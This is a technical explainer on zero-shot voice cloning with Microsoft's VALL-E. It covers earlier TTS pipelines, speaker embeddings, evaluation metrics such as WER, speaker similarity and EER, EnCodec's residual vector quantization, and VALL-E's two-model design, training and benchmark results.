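# Zero-shot voice cloning with VALL-E: spoken technical content, quiz agents, voice imitation and safeguards

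## Text-to-speech, voice cloning and how they are measured

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. VALL-E, a TTS system that Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, can speak any English text in a person's voice after receiving a three-second recording of that person. This is called zero-shot voice cloning because the model needs no retraining for the new voice and the speaker need not appear in its training data. For much of the history of TTS, developers had to record hundreds of hours of one talker in a laboratory for each voice they wanted (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by some 7,000 speakers, where earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours. Much as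 a language model predicts text, VALL-E predicts a sequence of audio tokens, the whole numbers that a neural codec (a network that compresses sound) uses to describe slices of audio. Jurafsky and Martin use VALL-E as their example of how modern TTS works.

### The pipeline before VALL-E

Most neural TTS systems of the preceding years worked in three stages, which *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) calls text analysis, the acoustic model and the vocoder.

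Text analysis first spells out anything that isn't pronounced as written, so "1989" becomes "nineteen eighty nine". It then converts letters into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. "Ship" has four letters but three phonemes, because "sh" is a single sound.

The acoustic model turns the phonemes into a mel spectrogram. A spectrogram is a table of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and applies a Fourier transform to each, which splits the sound into its frequencies. The mel version regroups those frequencies on a scale modelled on human hearing, with fine detail in the low range, which matters most for understanding speech, and coarse detail in the high range. Tacotron 2, the Google system described in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram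 Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017), uses 50-millisecond windows, starts a new one every 12.5 milliseconds, and has 80 frequency bands. One second of speech therefore becomes 80 columns of 80 numbers, or 6,400 numbers, compared with 24,000 samples in the waveform. Tacotron 2, which takes letters as input instead of phonemes, predicts the columns in order, each from the text and the columns before it. At every step it also estimates the probability that the utterance is over, and it stops when that probability passes one half.

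The vocoder has to rebuild a waveform from this table. This is difficult because a mel spectrogram omits much of the fine detail and the phase (the position of each wave within its cycle). Shen and colleagues used WaveNet for this, a neural network that generates audio one sample at a time.

Text-to-speech results were already very good for a single voice. Shen and colleagues trained a system on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. On a naturalness scale from 1 to 5, listeners gave the system an average of 4.53 and the speaker's real recordings 4.58. Reproducing other people's voices remained hard.

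### Two ways to copy a new voice

A TTS model for many speakers can be written as *f*(*t*; *W*, *e*), where *t* is the text, *W* the parameters that all speakers share, and *e* a speaker embedding, a short list of numbers that represents one voice. Training adjusts *W*, and one *e* per training speaker, to minimize the difference between the generated audio and the real recordings. A speaker outside the training data has no *e*, and *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of obtaining one.

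In speaker adaptation, developers continue training the model on a new speaker's recordings and their transcripts. They can adjust *e* alone, which took about eight hours per voice in the experiments of Arık and colleagues, or adjust *W* as well, which took at most five minutes but required storing about 25 million parameters per speaker. Adjusting the whole model can also cause overfitting when there are very few recordings, so that the model fits those clips but handles new sentences badly. Whole-model adaptation scored 2.32 out of 5 for naturalness with one clip and 3.16 with ten.

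In speaker encoding, a second network computes the embedding directly from the audio, so that *e* = *g*(recording). This needs no transcript, took Arık and colleagues a few seconds, and stores only 512 numbers per voice. However, when they trained *g* together with the rest of the model, it drifted towards an average voice that kept the total error low but didn't closely resemble any speaker. They had to train *g* separately to reproduce embeddings that the main model had already learned.

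Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, used a better encoder from speaker verification, software that checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. They trained it on speech from 18,000 speakers, without transcripts. The system's copies of new voices were still only moderately good. On VCTK, a collection of clean recordings by 109 English speakers, listeners rated similarity to the real person at 4.22 out of 5 for voices in the training data and 3.28 for voices outside it. The new voices sounded no less natural (4.20 against 4.07), so, at least in this system, the loss was in similarity to the speaker.

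Part of that loss comes from training on too few speakers. When Jia and colleagues had a synthesiser trained on 98 VCTK speakers imitate audiobook readers from another collection, LibriSpeech, similarity fell to 1.82. Their listeners gave almost the same score, 1.83, to pairs of real LibriSpeech recordings by two different people of the same gender. Accent also played a part, since the encoder had learned only from North American speech and most VCTK speakers are British. Longer recordings of the target helped only up to a point. Similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of speech to 3.31 with three, then levelled off. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the embedding, which is too small to hold what a longer recording could add.

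The gap between familiar and new speakers still existed just before VALL-E. *Content-Dependent Fine-Grained Speaker Embedding for Zero-Shot Speaker Adaptation in Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2022) reports scores of 4.11 for familiar speakers and 3.51 for new ones with its best method. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to limited training data. Older systems needed clean studio recordings, which were always scarce, and a model trained on few voices generalises poorly to others.

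### YourTTS, the system VALL-E had to beat

Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, which they regarded as the best zero-shot system available. *YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) used speaker encoding, in which a verification network turns a short clip into an embedding that goes to almost every part of the synthesiser. In other respects YourTTS had already departed from the classic pipeline. It takes plain letters, because many languages lack good tools for finding phonemes. It also has no mel spectrogram, because the acoustic model and the vocoder train together and share their own internal representation.

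YourTTS was a strong baseline. On VCTK speakers who were not in its training data, its similarity ratings (4.06 to 4.17, depending on the version) nearly matched the 4.19 given to real recordings. It did much worse on voices unlike its training data. Its Portuguese training material came from one man, and its zero-shot copy of one Portuguese-speaking woman scored only 2.77 for similarity. Casanova and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on 20 seconds of her speech, which raised the score to 4.43 but made the output slightly less natural.

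Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with the publicly released YourTTS model, which was trained on hundreds of hours of speech, while VALL-E was trained on tens of thousands. Better results for VALL-E are therefore evidence for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much of the gain came from audio tokens and how much from the much larger training set.

### The measures

Word error rate (WER) tests whether the audio contains the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated speech, and a program compares the transcript with the original text:

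WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the text

If a voice reads the twelve-word sentence "the derivative of sine x with respect to x is cosine x" and the recogniser returns "derivative of sign x with respect to x is is cosine x", one word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 3/12, or 25%. But "sine" and "sign" sound the same, so the recogniser made that error, not the voice. Recognisers also mishear real people, and the one in VALL-E's tests had a WER of 2.2% on human recordings. WER also counts a missing "the" the same as a missing "not". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate TTS, note that it doesn't measure whether the key information got through.

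Speaker similarity is a score for how alike two voices are. A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, −3), the similarity is 0. The scale runs from −1 to 1 and is not a percentage. In VALL-E's tests, pairs of genuine recordings by the same person averaged only about 0.75. Synthetic speech can score higher than real speech. On VCTK, Casanova and colleagues measured 0.864 for their best synthetic speech and 0.824 for real speech. They suspect that breathing sounds in the real recordings interfered with the recognition model.

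Listeners supply the other scores. The similarity mean opinion score (SMOS) is their average rating, from 1 to 5, of how much a clip sounds like the target speaker. If six listeners give ratings of 4, 4.5, 4, 5, 3.5 and 4.5, the SMOS is 25.5/6 = 4.25. Even genuine recordings score below 5, because a person's voice varies from one sentence to the next. Jia and colleagues measured 4.67 for real VCTK speakers and 4.33 for real LibriSpeech readers.

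The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) measures naturalness against a reference. Listeners hear two versions and rate how much better or worse one is than the other, from −3 to 3, where 0 means no difference. If five of twelve listeners answer +1, four answer 0 and three answer −1, the CMOS is 2/12, or about +0.17. Comparing versions side by side reveals differences that separate ratings miss. Listeners rated Tacotron 2 and its human speaker almost equally when they heard each alone, but in direct comparison the synthetic speech scored −0.27, a small but statistically significant preference for the human. Raters mostly attributed this preference to occasional mispronunciations.

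The equal error rate (EER) measures the accuracy of a yes-or-no detector, such as a speaker verifier that accepts any pair of recordings whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the verifier accept fewer impostors but reject more genuine speakers. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent. Suppose a verifier judges 100 genuine pairs and 100 impostor pairs. At a threshold of 0.5 it rejects 2 genuine pairs and accepts 12 impostor pairs; at 0.6 it rejects 6 and accepts 6; at 0.7 it rejects 15 and accepts 3. Its EER is therefore 6%.

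Researchers also use the EER to grade clones, but whether a low value is good depends on the test. Jia and colleagues tested whether a verifier would match synthetic speech to the right person among 21 real speakers. A low EER therefore indicated good cloning, and their better synthesiser reached 5 to 6%, compared with 1 to 2% for real speech. According to *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025), other studies have the verifier compare synthetic–genuine pairs with genuine–genuine pairs. An EER of zero then means that the verifier can always tell the clone from the real speaker, so a low EER indicates a poor clone.

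Because the cosine score comes from a verification model, researchers have tended to pick the model with the lowest EER and assume that it measures likeness best. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, using 16,905 pairs of recordings by different people, which listeners had rated for how similar the two speakers sound. Across 35 ways of training a verifier, there was almost no rank correlation (+0.07) between its EER and its agreement with listeners. Two verifiers with the same EER of 1.47% had agreement scores of 0.11 and 0.41, though they differed only in training objective. The recordings were of real voices, so the result does not necessarily apply to clones, but it suggests that a lead of a few hundredths in cosine similarity is weak evidence of which of two good copies a listener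 would find closer.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

YourTTS has a similarity score of 0.856 in the paper by Casanova and colleagues and 0.337 in the VALL-E paper. Both scores are for voices outside its training data, but the two papers used different speaker-recognition models and different selections of audiobook recordings. The first used clips of at least five seconds, and the second used three-second clips. Comparing the 0.856 with VALL-E's own score, which is below 0.6, would make the older system look better. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) scores one set of synthetic voices with four recognition models and warns against comparing values across them.

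Smaller choices in how a system is tested also affect its scores. Yang and colleagues ran one TTS model, MaskGCT, on two subsets of the LibriSpeech test data, both used in published papers. Its WER was 2.63% on the subset of 40 sentences and 4.22% on the subset of 1,234. They also computed similarity in two ways for a task in which the model continues a real recording. The score was 0.754 when they excluded the real opening seconds from the comparison, as the VALL-E paper does, and 0.905 when they included them, as the paper on its successor VALL-E 2 does. A gap of that size can be larger than the differences between competing systems.

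Listener scores are even harder to compare between studies, because they depend on who listens, what equipment they use and which other clips they hear. The scale can also differ. Arık and colleagues, for example, measured similarity out of 4, not 5. Yang and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare opinion scores directly between studies, and say that ranking a new system against an old one requires playing both to the same listeners in the same test.

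## How a neural codec turns a voice into tokens

A language model picks each next item from a fixed list, and raw audio is poorly suited to this. VALL-E works with audio that has 24,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible values. To generate a ten-second sentence sample by sample, a model would have to choose among those values 240,000 times. WaveNet, the vocoder in Tacotron 2, reduces the options to 256 by rounding each sample, but it remains slow because the sequence is no shorter. The sequence's length is a bigger problem than the number of options. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compare each item with the others in the sequence, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation.

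Wang and colleagues shortened the sequence with EnCodec, a neural codec that Meta's researchers had built to compress audio for transmission.

### EnCodec, from waveform to tokens and back

Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, describe a network with an encoder, a quantizer and a decoder.

The encoder shortens the waveform in four steps, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so every 320 samples become one frame. At 24,000 samples a second, this gives 75 frames a second, each covering about 13 milliseconds. Each frame is a vector of 128 numbers. The quantizer finds similar vectors in its codebooks, which are learned lists of vectors, and keeps only their positions in the lists. VALL-E uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, so each frame becomes eight whole numbers, the audio tokens. The decoder looks up the eight entries, adds them together and reverses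 the encoder's steps to produce a waveform, so VALL-E needs no separate vocoder.

All three parts train together. Training penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt audio, both in the waveform and in mel spectrograms computed with several window lengths. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell rebuilt audio from real audio. The codec also learns to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real, which reduces audible artefacts.

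The bit rate follows from these numbers. Picking one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so:

75 frames × 8 tokens × 10 bits = 6,000 bits a second

The raw waveform takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits a second, 64 times as many as the tokens. A three-second voice prompt has 3 × 75 = 225 frames with 8 tokens each, so the codec represents it with 225 × 8 = 1,800 tokens instead of 72,000 samples.

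Using more codebooks gives better sound but leaves the language model more to predict. Défossez and colleagues had listeners rate the quality of EnCodec's output from 1 to 100:

| Bits a second | Codebooks | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2 | 49.2 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| 6,000 (VALL-E) | 8 | 83.1 | 69.4 |
| 12,000 | 16 | 90.6 | 80.1 |
| Original recording | – | 95.5 | 93.9 |

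At VALL-E's setting, clean speech loses about 12 points and noisy speech about 24, so the codec probably degrades a voice prompt recorded in a noisy place more than one recorded in a quiet room.

### Residual vector quantization

At 6,000 bits a second, each frame gets 80 bits. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoundStream* that a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries to use all 80 bits, more than any computer could store. Their codec, developed at Google before EnCodec, instead uses residual vector quantization, which EnCodec adopted. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each hold only 8,192 vectors in total, but picking one from each gives 1,024⁸ = 2⁸⁰ possible combinations.

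The algorithm takes a vector *y* from the encoder and works through the codebooks in order:

1. Set the residual *r* to *y*.
2. Find the entry in the current codebook that is closest to *r*, and record its position as a token.
3. Subtract that entry from *r*.
4. Go to the next codebook and repeat from step 2 until none is left.

The decoder's approximation of *y* is the sum of the chosen entries.

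Take *y* = (7, 3) and two codebooks of four entries each. The table gives the squared distance from each entry to the residual at that entry's stage.

| Position | Codebook 1 | Distance² to (7, 3) | Codebook 2 | Distance² to (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 58 | (2, 2) | 10 |
| 1 | (8, 0) | **10** | (2, −2) | 34 |
| 2 | (0, 8) | 74 | (−2, 2) | **2** |
| 3 | (8, 8) | 26 | (−2, −2) | 26 |

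The closest entry in the first codebook is (8, 0), so the first token is 1 and the residual is (7, 3) − (8, 0) = (−1, 3). The entry closest to this residual in the second codebook is (−2, 2), so the second token is 2. The codec stores only the pair 1, 2. The decoder computes (8, 0) + (−2, 2) = (6, 2), which differs from the original by (1, 1). A third codebook would encode this remaining residual.

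The first token alone left an error of length √10 ≈ 3.2, and the second cut it to √2 ≈ 1.4. Similarly, with real codebooks, the first token gives a rough version of the frame and each later one adds a finer correction. During training, EnCodec uses a varying number of codebooks, so one network can work at every bit rate in the listening test. VALL-E also relies on this order, since it predicts the first token of every frame before the other seven.

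### What the tokens keep and what HuBERT's lose

A codec has to rebuild the whole recording, so its tokens must encode the voice, the echo of the room and the background noise as well as the words. Researchers call these tokens acoustic tokens.

HuBERT, a speech model that Wang and colleagues considered as an alternative source of tokens, instead learns to predict what belongs in hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding speech. Researchers then sort the network's internal vectors into clusters, often a few hundred, and use the cluster numbers as tokens. These are usually called "semantic tokens", but *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a survey, argues that "phonetic tokens" is a better term because they are closer to phonetic units and typically carry no meaning.

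Phonetic tokens lose most of the information about the speaker because their training doesn't require enough detail to rebuild the sound. With so few clusters, one person's "sh" usually lands in the same cluster as everyone else's. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) measures how well 200 HuBERT clusters line up with different labels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The score is 46.64 for phonemes, 1.95 for speakers and 0.21 for gender.

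Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, tested what this does to a voice. Their system combines SoundStream's acoustic tokens with phonetic tokens from a model similar to HuBERT. They used a classifier trained to recognise 291 speakers, for which guessing would be right 0.3% of the time:

| Audio given to the classifier | Speaker recognised |
|---|---|
| Speech rebuilt from acoustic tokens | 100% |
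| Speech generated from phonetic tokens alone | 3.2% |
| New speech continuing a three-second voice prompt | 92.6% |

Phonetic tokens preserved the words much better than the voice. Speech generated from them had a word error rate of 6.0%, compared with 2.5% for the original recordings, but each run sounded like a different speaker in a different room. Rhythm and intonation changed only slightly between runs, so the tokens also encode some of the speaker's delivery.

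Phonetic tokens rebuild audio poorly even with more bits. When Borsos and colleagues also compared the two kinds of token at 6,000 bits a second, phonetic tokens scored 1.4 and acoustic tokens 3.9 on an automatic measure of how close the rebuilt audio is to the original. But acoustic tokens are much worse at separating similar sounds, such as the vowels in "bit" and "bet". A language model that Borsos and colleagues trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker's voice but often babbled. VALL-E can do without phonetic tokens because it receives the phonemes of the text.

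Wang and colleagues write that tokens like HuBERT's discard the speaker's identity, which slightly overstates the loss. In *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022), a classifier that read whole sequences of HuBERT tokens picked the right speaker out of 40 about 62% of the time. Yeh and Tang likewise conclude in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (2024) that clustering doesn't cleanly separate speaker from content. A classifier can combine faint traces of the speaker across a sentence, but in AudioLM those traces were far too weak to reproduce the voice.

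Acoustic tokens describe the whole sound of a recording, so VALL-E copies more than the speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues found that when the voice prompt has an echo or sounds angry, the generated speech does too. This is useful for matching a scene, but it also makes the result depend on the choice of recording.

### The codec's own cost

Encoding and decoding a voice loses some of the speaker's likeness, even with no language model involved. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) encoded real recordings with EnCodec at 6,000 bits a second and decoded them straight away with Vocos, a newer decoder. Speaker similarity to another recording of the same person fell from 0.779 to 0.715, while the WER barely moved, from 1.6% to 1.7%. VALL-E, which they retrained for the comparison, had a similarity score of 0.633. If the losses add up, the codec accounts for 0.064 of the 0.146 gap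 between VALL-E and real speech, or a little under half. A better language model using the same tokens could therefore close only part of that gap.

It is less clear how much of this loss people can hear. Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025), in *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, found that speaker verification gets steadily worse as the bit rate falls. They suspect that codecs tuned to sound good discard details that verifiers need. Listeners seem less sensitive to the loss. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), they could still make out speaker and accent when the audio quality had dropped, though they rated real recordings highest. Results also depend on the verifier. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) reports that a weak one can reverse the ranking of codecs.

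### Fewer frames, and vectors in place of tokens

At the setting VALL-E uses, EnCodec produces 600 tokens a second, or 2.16 million for an hour of speech. Later tokenizer research has mostly aimed to reduce this rate. Mimi, for example, uses eight codebooks of 2,048 entries at 12.5 frames a second, which gives 100 tokens a second. Each token takes 11 bits, so the bitrate is 1,100 bits a second.

Compressing speech with a codec can remove much of the speaker's identity. *LILAC* (2026) reports speaker-verification results for nearly 12,000 clips after one pass through various codecs. The equal error rate (EER) was 8.26% for Mimi and 2.11% for DualCodec, which has a similar bit rate, so a codec's design matters as well as its bit rate. The EER was 0.14% for clips that had only gone through a 7 kHz filter.

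Microsoft's VibeVoice uses only 7.5 frames a second and has no codebooks for its audio. Its encoder turns every 3,200 samples into one vector, which the system uses without rounding it to a codebook entry. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90 minutes of speech can fit into the model's memory this way, since 90 minutes come to 40,500 vectors and the model can handle about 65,000 items. It also reports 80 times better compression than EnCodec, a figure that comes from dividing EnCodec's 600 tokens a second by VibeVoice's 7.5 vectors a second. The sequence is 80 times shorter, but the amount of data has not shrunk by that factor, because an unrounded vector can hold far more than a 10-bit token.

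VibeVoice's rebuilt speech sounds clean but follows the original less closely than EnCodec's does. On clean audiobook recordings, VibeVoice scored 4.18 on an automatic estimate of naturalness, compared with 3.04 for EnCodec and 4.06 for the real recordings. On STOI, which estimates intelligibility by comparing the rebuilt signal with the original, VibeVoice scored 0.828 and EnCodec scored 0.939.

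Skipping the codebooks avoids the rounding error, which gets worse as each frame covers more time, but it makes prediction harder. With tokens, a model computes a probability for each of the 1,024 codebook entries and draws one. The possible vectors can't be listed this way, so VibeVoice adds a small diffusion network. Guided by the language model, this network starts from random numbers and refines them into the next vector in ten steps.

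Vectors also make long speech less stable. A predicted token is always a valid codebook entry, but a predicted vector can be slightly off, and the model bases its next prediction on that vector. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *FireRedTTS3* how such errors can add up until the voice changes or the intonation collapses. To counter this, they train their vectors to resemble the internal features of a speech-understanding model.

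In *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens*, Luo, Gu and Yao (2026) measured the drift in a system with about eight vectors a second. They generated clips of about 50 seconds and scored each ten-second stretch separately. Under one setting, speaker similarity fell from 0.742 in the first stretch to 0.402 in the last, and the WER reached 31%. Changing how the system steers the diffusion steps raised similarity in the last stretch to 0.679 and cut the WER to 5%. This problem doesn't show up in short tests such as the common benchmark Seed-TTS-eval, where the system's English clips average about four seconds.

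On such short clips, neither approach is clearly better. Luo and colleagues list English similarity scores of 0.720 for CosyVoice 3, which uses tokens, and 0.753 for VoxCPM2 and 0.689 for VibeVoice, which both use vectors. Their own vector system scored between 0.615 and 0.630. These systems also differ in size and training data, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of using tokens or vectors. Tokens were still more common in late 2026, according to *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026), although a growing number of systems use vectors.

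*21Codec* (2026), another recent approach, keeps most information about the speaker out of the tokens and gives the voice to the decoder separately as an embedding. This raised speaker similarity for unfamiliar voices from 0.818 to 0.903, but the word error rate rose from 4.7% to 9.5%.

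## How VALL-E speaks in a voice it has heard for three seconds

For VALL-E, a recording is a table of audio tokens with one row per frame and one column per codebook. Ten seconds of speech fill 750 rows and eight columns. The system has to produce such a table for a sentence that the target speaker may never have said, and Wang and colleagues write the task as a conditional probability:

*p*(*C* | *x*, *P*)

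*C* is the table to generate, *x* is the phoneme sequence, and *P* is the voice prompt's table. Wang and colleagues expected the trained model to take the words from *x* and the voice from *P*, though the formula does not assign those roles.

### Two models for one table

VALL-E splits the work between two transformers. A sequential model (the technical term is autoregressive) predicts the first column from top to bottom, one token at a time. A parallel model (non-autoregressive) then fills in columns two to eight, one whole column per pass. If *c*₁ to *c*₈ are the columns of *C*, and *P*₁ is the first column of the prompt, the formula becomes:

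*p*(*C* | *x*, *P*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*, *P*₁) × *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *x*, *P*) × … × *p*(*c*₈ | *c*₁, …, *c*₇, *x*, *P*)

The sequential model computes the first factor and the parallel model the other seven. The first factor is itself a product, with one term for each token *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ in the column:

*p*(*c*₁ | *x*, *P*₁) = *p*(*a*₁ | *x*, *P*₁) × *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁, *x*, *P*₁) × … × *p*(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁, *x*, *P*₁)

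Each token in the first column depends on all the tokens above it. In each later column, the parallel model predicts each token using the completed columns but not the other tokens in the same column.

This division suits the codec, whose first token gives a rough version of a frame and whose other seven refine it. The first column determines how long each sound lasts and where the pauses fall. People speak at very different speeds, and Wang and colleagues thought it would be hard to train a separate length predictor that worked for all of them. A sequential model doesn't need one, because it keeps adding tokens until it generates an end marker. The number of rows is then fixed, and the other columns only add detail. *SoundStorm* (2023) describes another token-based audio generator that can generate many of the finer tokens at once because they represent local detail.

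The split also makes generation much faster. Generating all eight columns token by token would take 6,000 steps for ten seconds of speech, whereas VALL-E needs about 750 steps and seven passes. *VALL-E R* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later version of the system, reports that the sequential model took 10.12 seconds for its 750 steps and the parallel model took 0.15 seconds. At the same speed per step, 6,000 steps would take about 81 seconds.

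Both models have 12 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head is part of the network and weighs how much each item in the sequence should contribute to the current one. Each model's layers contain about 150 million parameters in total, which is small for a language model. Attention in the sequential model covers only the phonemes and the earlier tokens, while in the parallel model it covers the whole sequence, including later frames. The parallel model represents each frame by adding up the vectors for the tokens it already has, much as the codec adds up codebook entries. It also receives the number of the column to predict, so one network can do all seven passes.

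### Training on 60,000 hours of audiobooks

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a collection of audiobooks without transcripts. To find the phonemes in these recordings, they used a speech recogniser they had trained on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech recordings. The resulting data contained more noise and transcription errors than the usual TTS training sets, but far more voices and ways of speaking.

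The recordings last a minute on average, and training used random excerpts of 10 to 20 seconds. Training ran for 800,000 steps on 16 Nvidia V100 GPUs, with 6,000 tokens per GPU in each step. If each frame counts as one token, each GPU processed 80 seconds of audio per step, and all 16 together processed about 21 minutes. That comes to about 284,000 hours over the whole run, or nearly five passes through the collection.

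VALL-E may not have needed quite so much data. Chen and colleagues trained versions of VALL-E 2, which has almost the same design, on different amounts of audiobook speech. In tests on LibriSpeech, 10,000 hours of training data gave nearly the same results as 50,000, and quality fell only when they used less than that. In tests on VCTK, whose speakers have a wide range of accents, speaker similarity kept improving with more data. The hours beyond 10,000 therefore seem to help mainly with voices unlike the typical audiobook reader's.

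### Why predicting the next token copies a voice

The sequential model's only training objective was to give a high probability to whichever token came next in a real recording, with no separate objective for imitating people. An audiobook excerpt normally has one reader, one microphone and one room throughout, so the early tokens are good evidence about the later ones.

Suppose a vowel can begin with any of eight equally common codebook entries, depending on the speaker. A model that ignores the voice can give each entry a probability of only 1/8, and its penalty in training is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If only two of the eight fit the speaker's voice in the preceding seconds, a model that uses those seconds can give each of the two a probability of 1/2, which cuts the penalty to 1 bit. Over billions of tokens, training therefore favors any computation that extracts the voice from what came before.

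During training, any opening stretch of a recording served as the prompt for what followed, because the data had no marker separating a prompt from the rest. To clone a stranger's voice, VALL-E puts a three-second recording of that person where the opening would be, and the most likely continuation is more speech in the same voice. The phonemes must cover the recording as well as the new speech, so VALL-E also needs a transcript of the recording, which it places before the new text.

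The parallel model fills whole columns at once and has no opening to continue from, so Wang and colleagues trained it with a random three-second stretch of the same recording as an explicit prompt. Each training step used one column, chosen at random from columns two to eight.

In-context learning means adapting to examples in the input without changing the model's parameters. In text models it depends heavily on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) found that induction heads also matter for speech in SpiritLM, a model of mixed text and speech tokens that can read a sentence aloud after a single example of the task. SpiritLM's speech partly matched the example's speaking rate, but not its pitch range. When the researchers disabled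 the strongest induction heads, the model could no longer do the task at all. SpiritLM uses HuBERT's tokens, which lose most of the speaker's identity, so the result supports copying as a mechanism but doesn't show how VALL-E reproduces a particular voice.

### One sentence from text to waveform

Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, a page of audio samples, includes the sentence "I must do something about it", which has 19 phonemes. Han and colleagues give a rate of about 105 phonemes in ten seconds. At that rate, the sentence should last around 1.8 seconds, or 135 frames, and a three-second voice prompt would contain about 32 phonemes.

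1. Text analysis converts the transcript of the prompt and the new sentence into 32 + 19 = 51 phonemes.
2. EnCodec converts the prompt into 225 rows of eight tokens, 1,800 in all.
3. The sequential model receives the 51 phonemes and the 225 tokens in the prompt's first column. It computes a probability for each of the 1,024 codebook entries and for the end marker, draws one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. After 135 tokens it draws the end marker, which is step 136.
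4. The parallel model receives the phonemes, all 1,800 prompt tokens and the 135 new ones, and predicts the 135 tokens of the second column at once. Six more passes complete the table. The seven passes produce 7 × 135 = 945 tokens.
5. EnCodec's decoder converts the 135 rows into 135 × 320 = 43,200 samples, which is 1.8 seconds of sound.

VALL-E has now produced 1,080 tokens by running its networks 136 + 7 = 143 times.

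In step 3 the sequential model draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. According to Chen and colleagues, always taking the most likely token makes VALL-E generate endless silence. If, for example, the probability of another silent token stays at 0.9 during a pause, a model that always takes the most likely token never leaves the pause, whereas random draws end it after ten tokens on average, or 0.13 seconds. Wang and colleagues also observed endless loops with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable sequences at each step.

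The parallel model takes the most likely token in every position. It can't get stuck, because the number of rows is already fixed. Random draws could also do harm, since the model chooses each token in a column separately, so neighbouring tokens might not fit together. *SoundStorm* reports that taking the most likely tokens in the final round for each codebook improved the sound.

Because of the random draws, VALL-E reads the same text differently each time. Wang and colleagues had it read "I must do something about it" twice, and only one version stressed "must". They suggest using this variety to make training data for speech recognisers.

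Accuracy also varies between attempts. Chen and colleagues retrained VALL-E on 50,000 hours of audiobooks and measured a WER of 3.1% with one attempt per sentence. When they generated five versions and kept the best, the WER fell to 0.8%. They chose the best version mainly by its WER, which biases the lower figure in the model's favour, but anyone with a speech recogniser could do the same with five times the computation.

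### Results on audiobook readers

For their main test, Wang and colleagues used 2.2 hours of LibriSpeech clips, each 4 to 10 seconds long, from speakers who were not in the training data. VALL-E received the text of each clip and three seconds of another recording of the same person. The automatic scores are averages over three runs. For the listening tests, the researchers used one sentence from each of 40 speakers. Six native speakers rated similarity (SMOS), and twelve compared naturalness (CMOS).

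| | WER | Speaker similarity | SMOS | CMOS against VALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.2% | 0.754 | 4.5 | +0.17 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | 4.38 | 0 |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 | 3.45 | −0.12 |

VALL-E's biggest advantage over YourTTS was in likeness to the speaker, which listeners rated 0.93 points higher. Its lead in naturalness was only 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Listeners rated its likeness almost as highly as that of real recordings, and the margins of error (±0.10) overlap. The gap was much wider in the speaker-recognition model's scores, which were 0.580 for VALL-E and 0.754 for real recordings. Six raters and 40 sentences are too few to show that people can't tell VALL-E's speech from real recordings.

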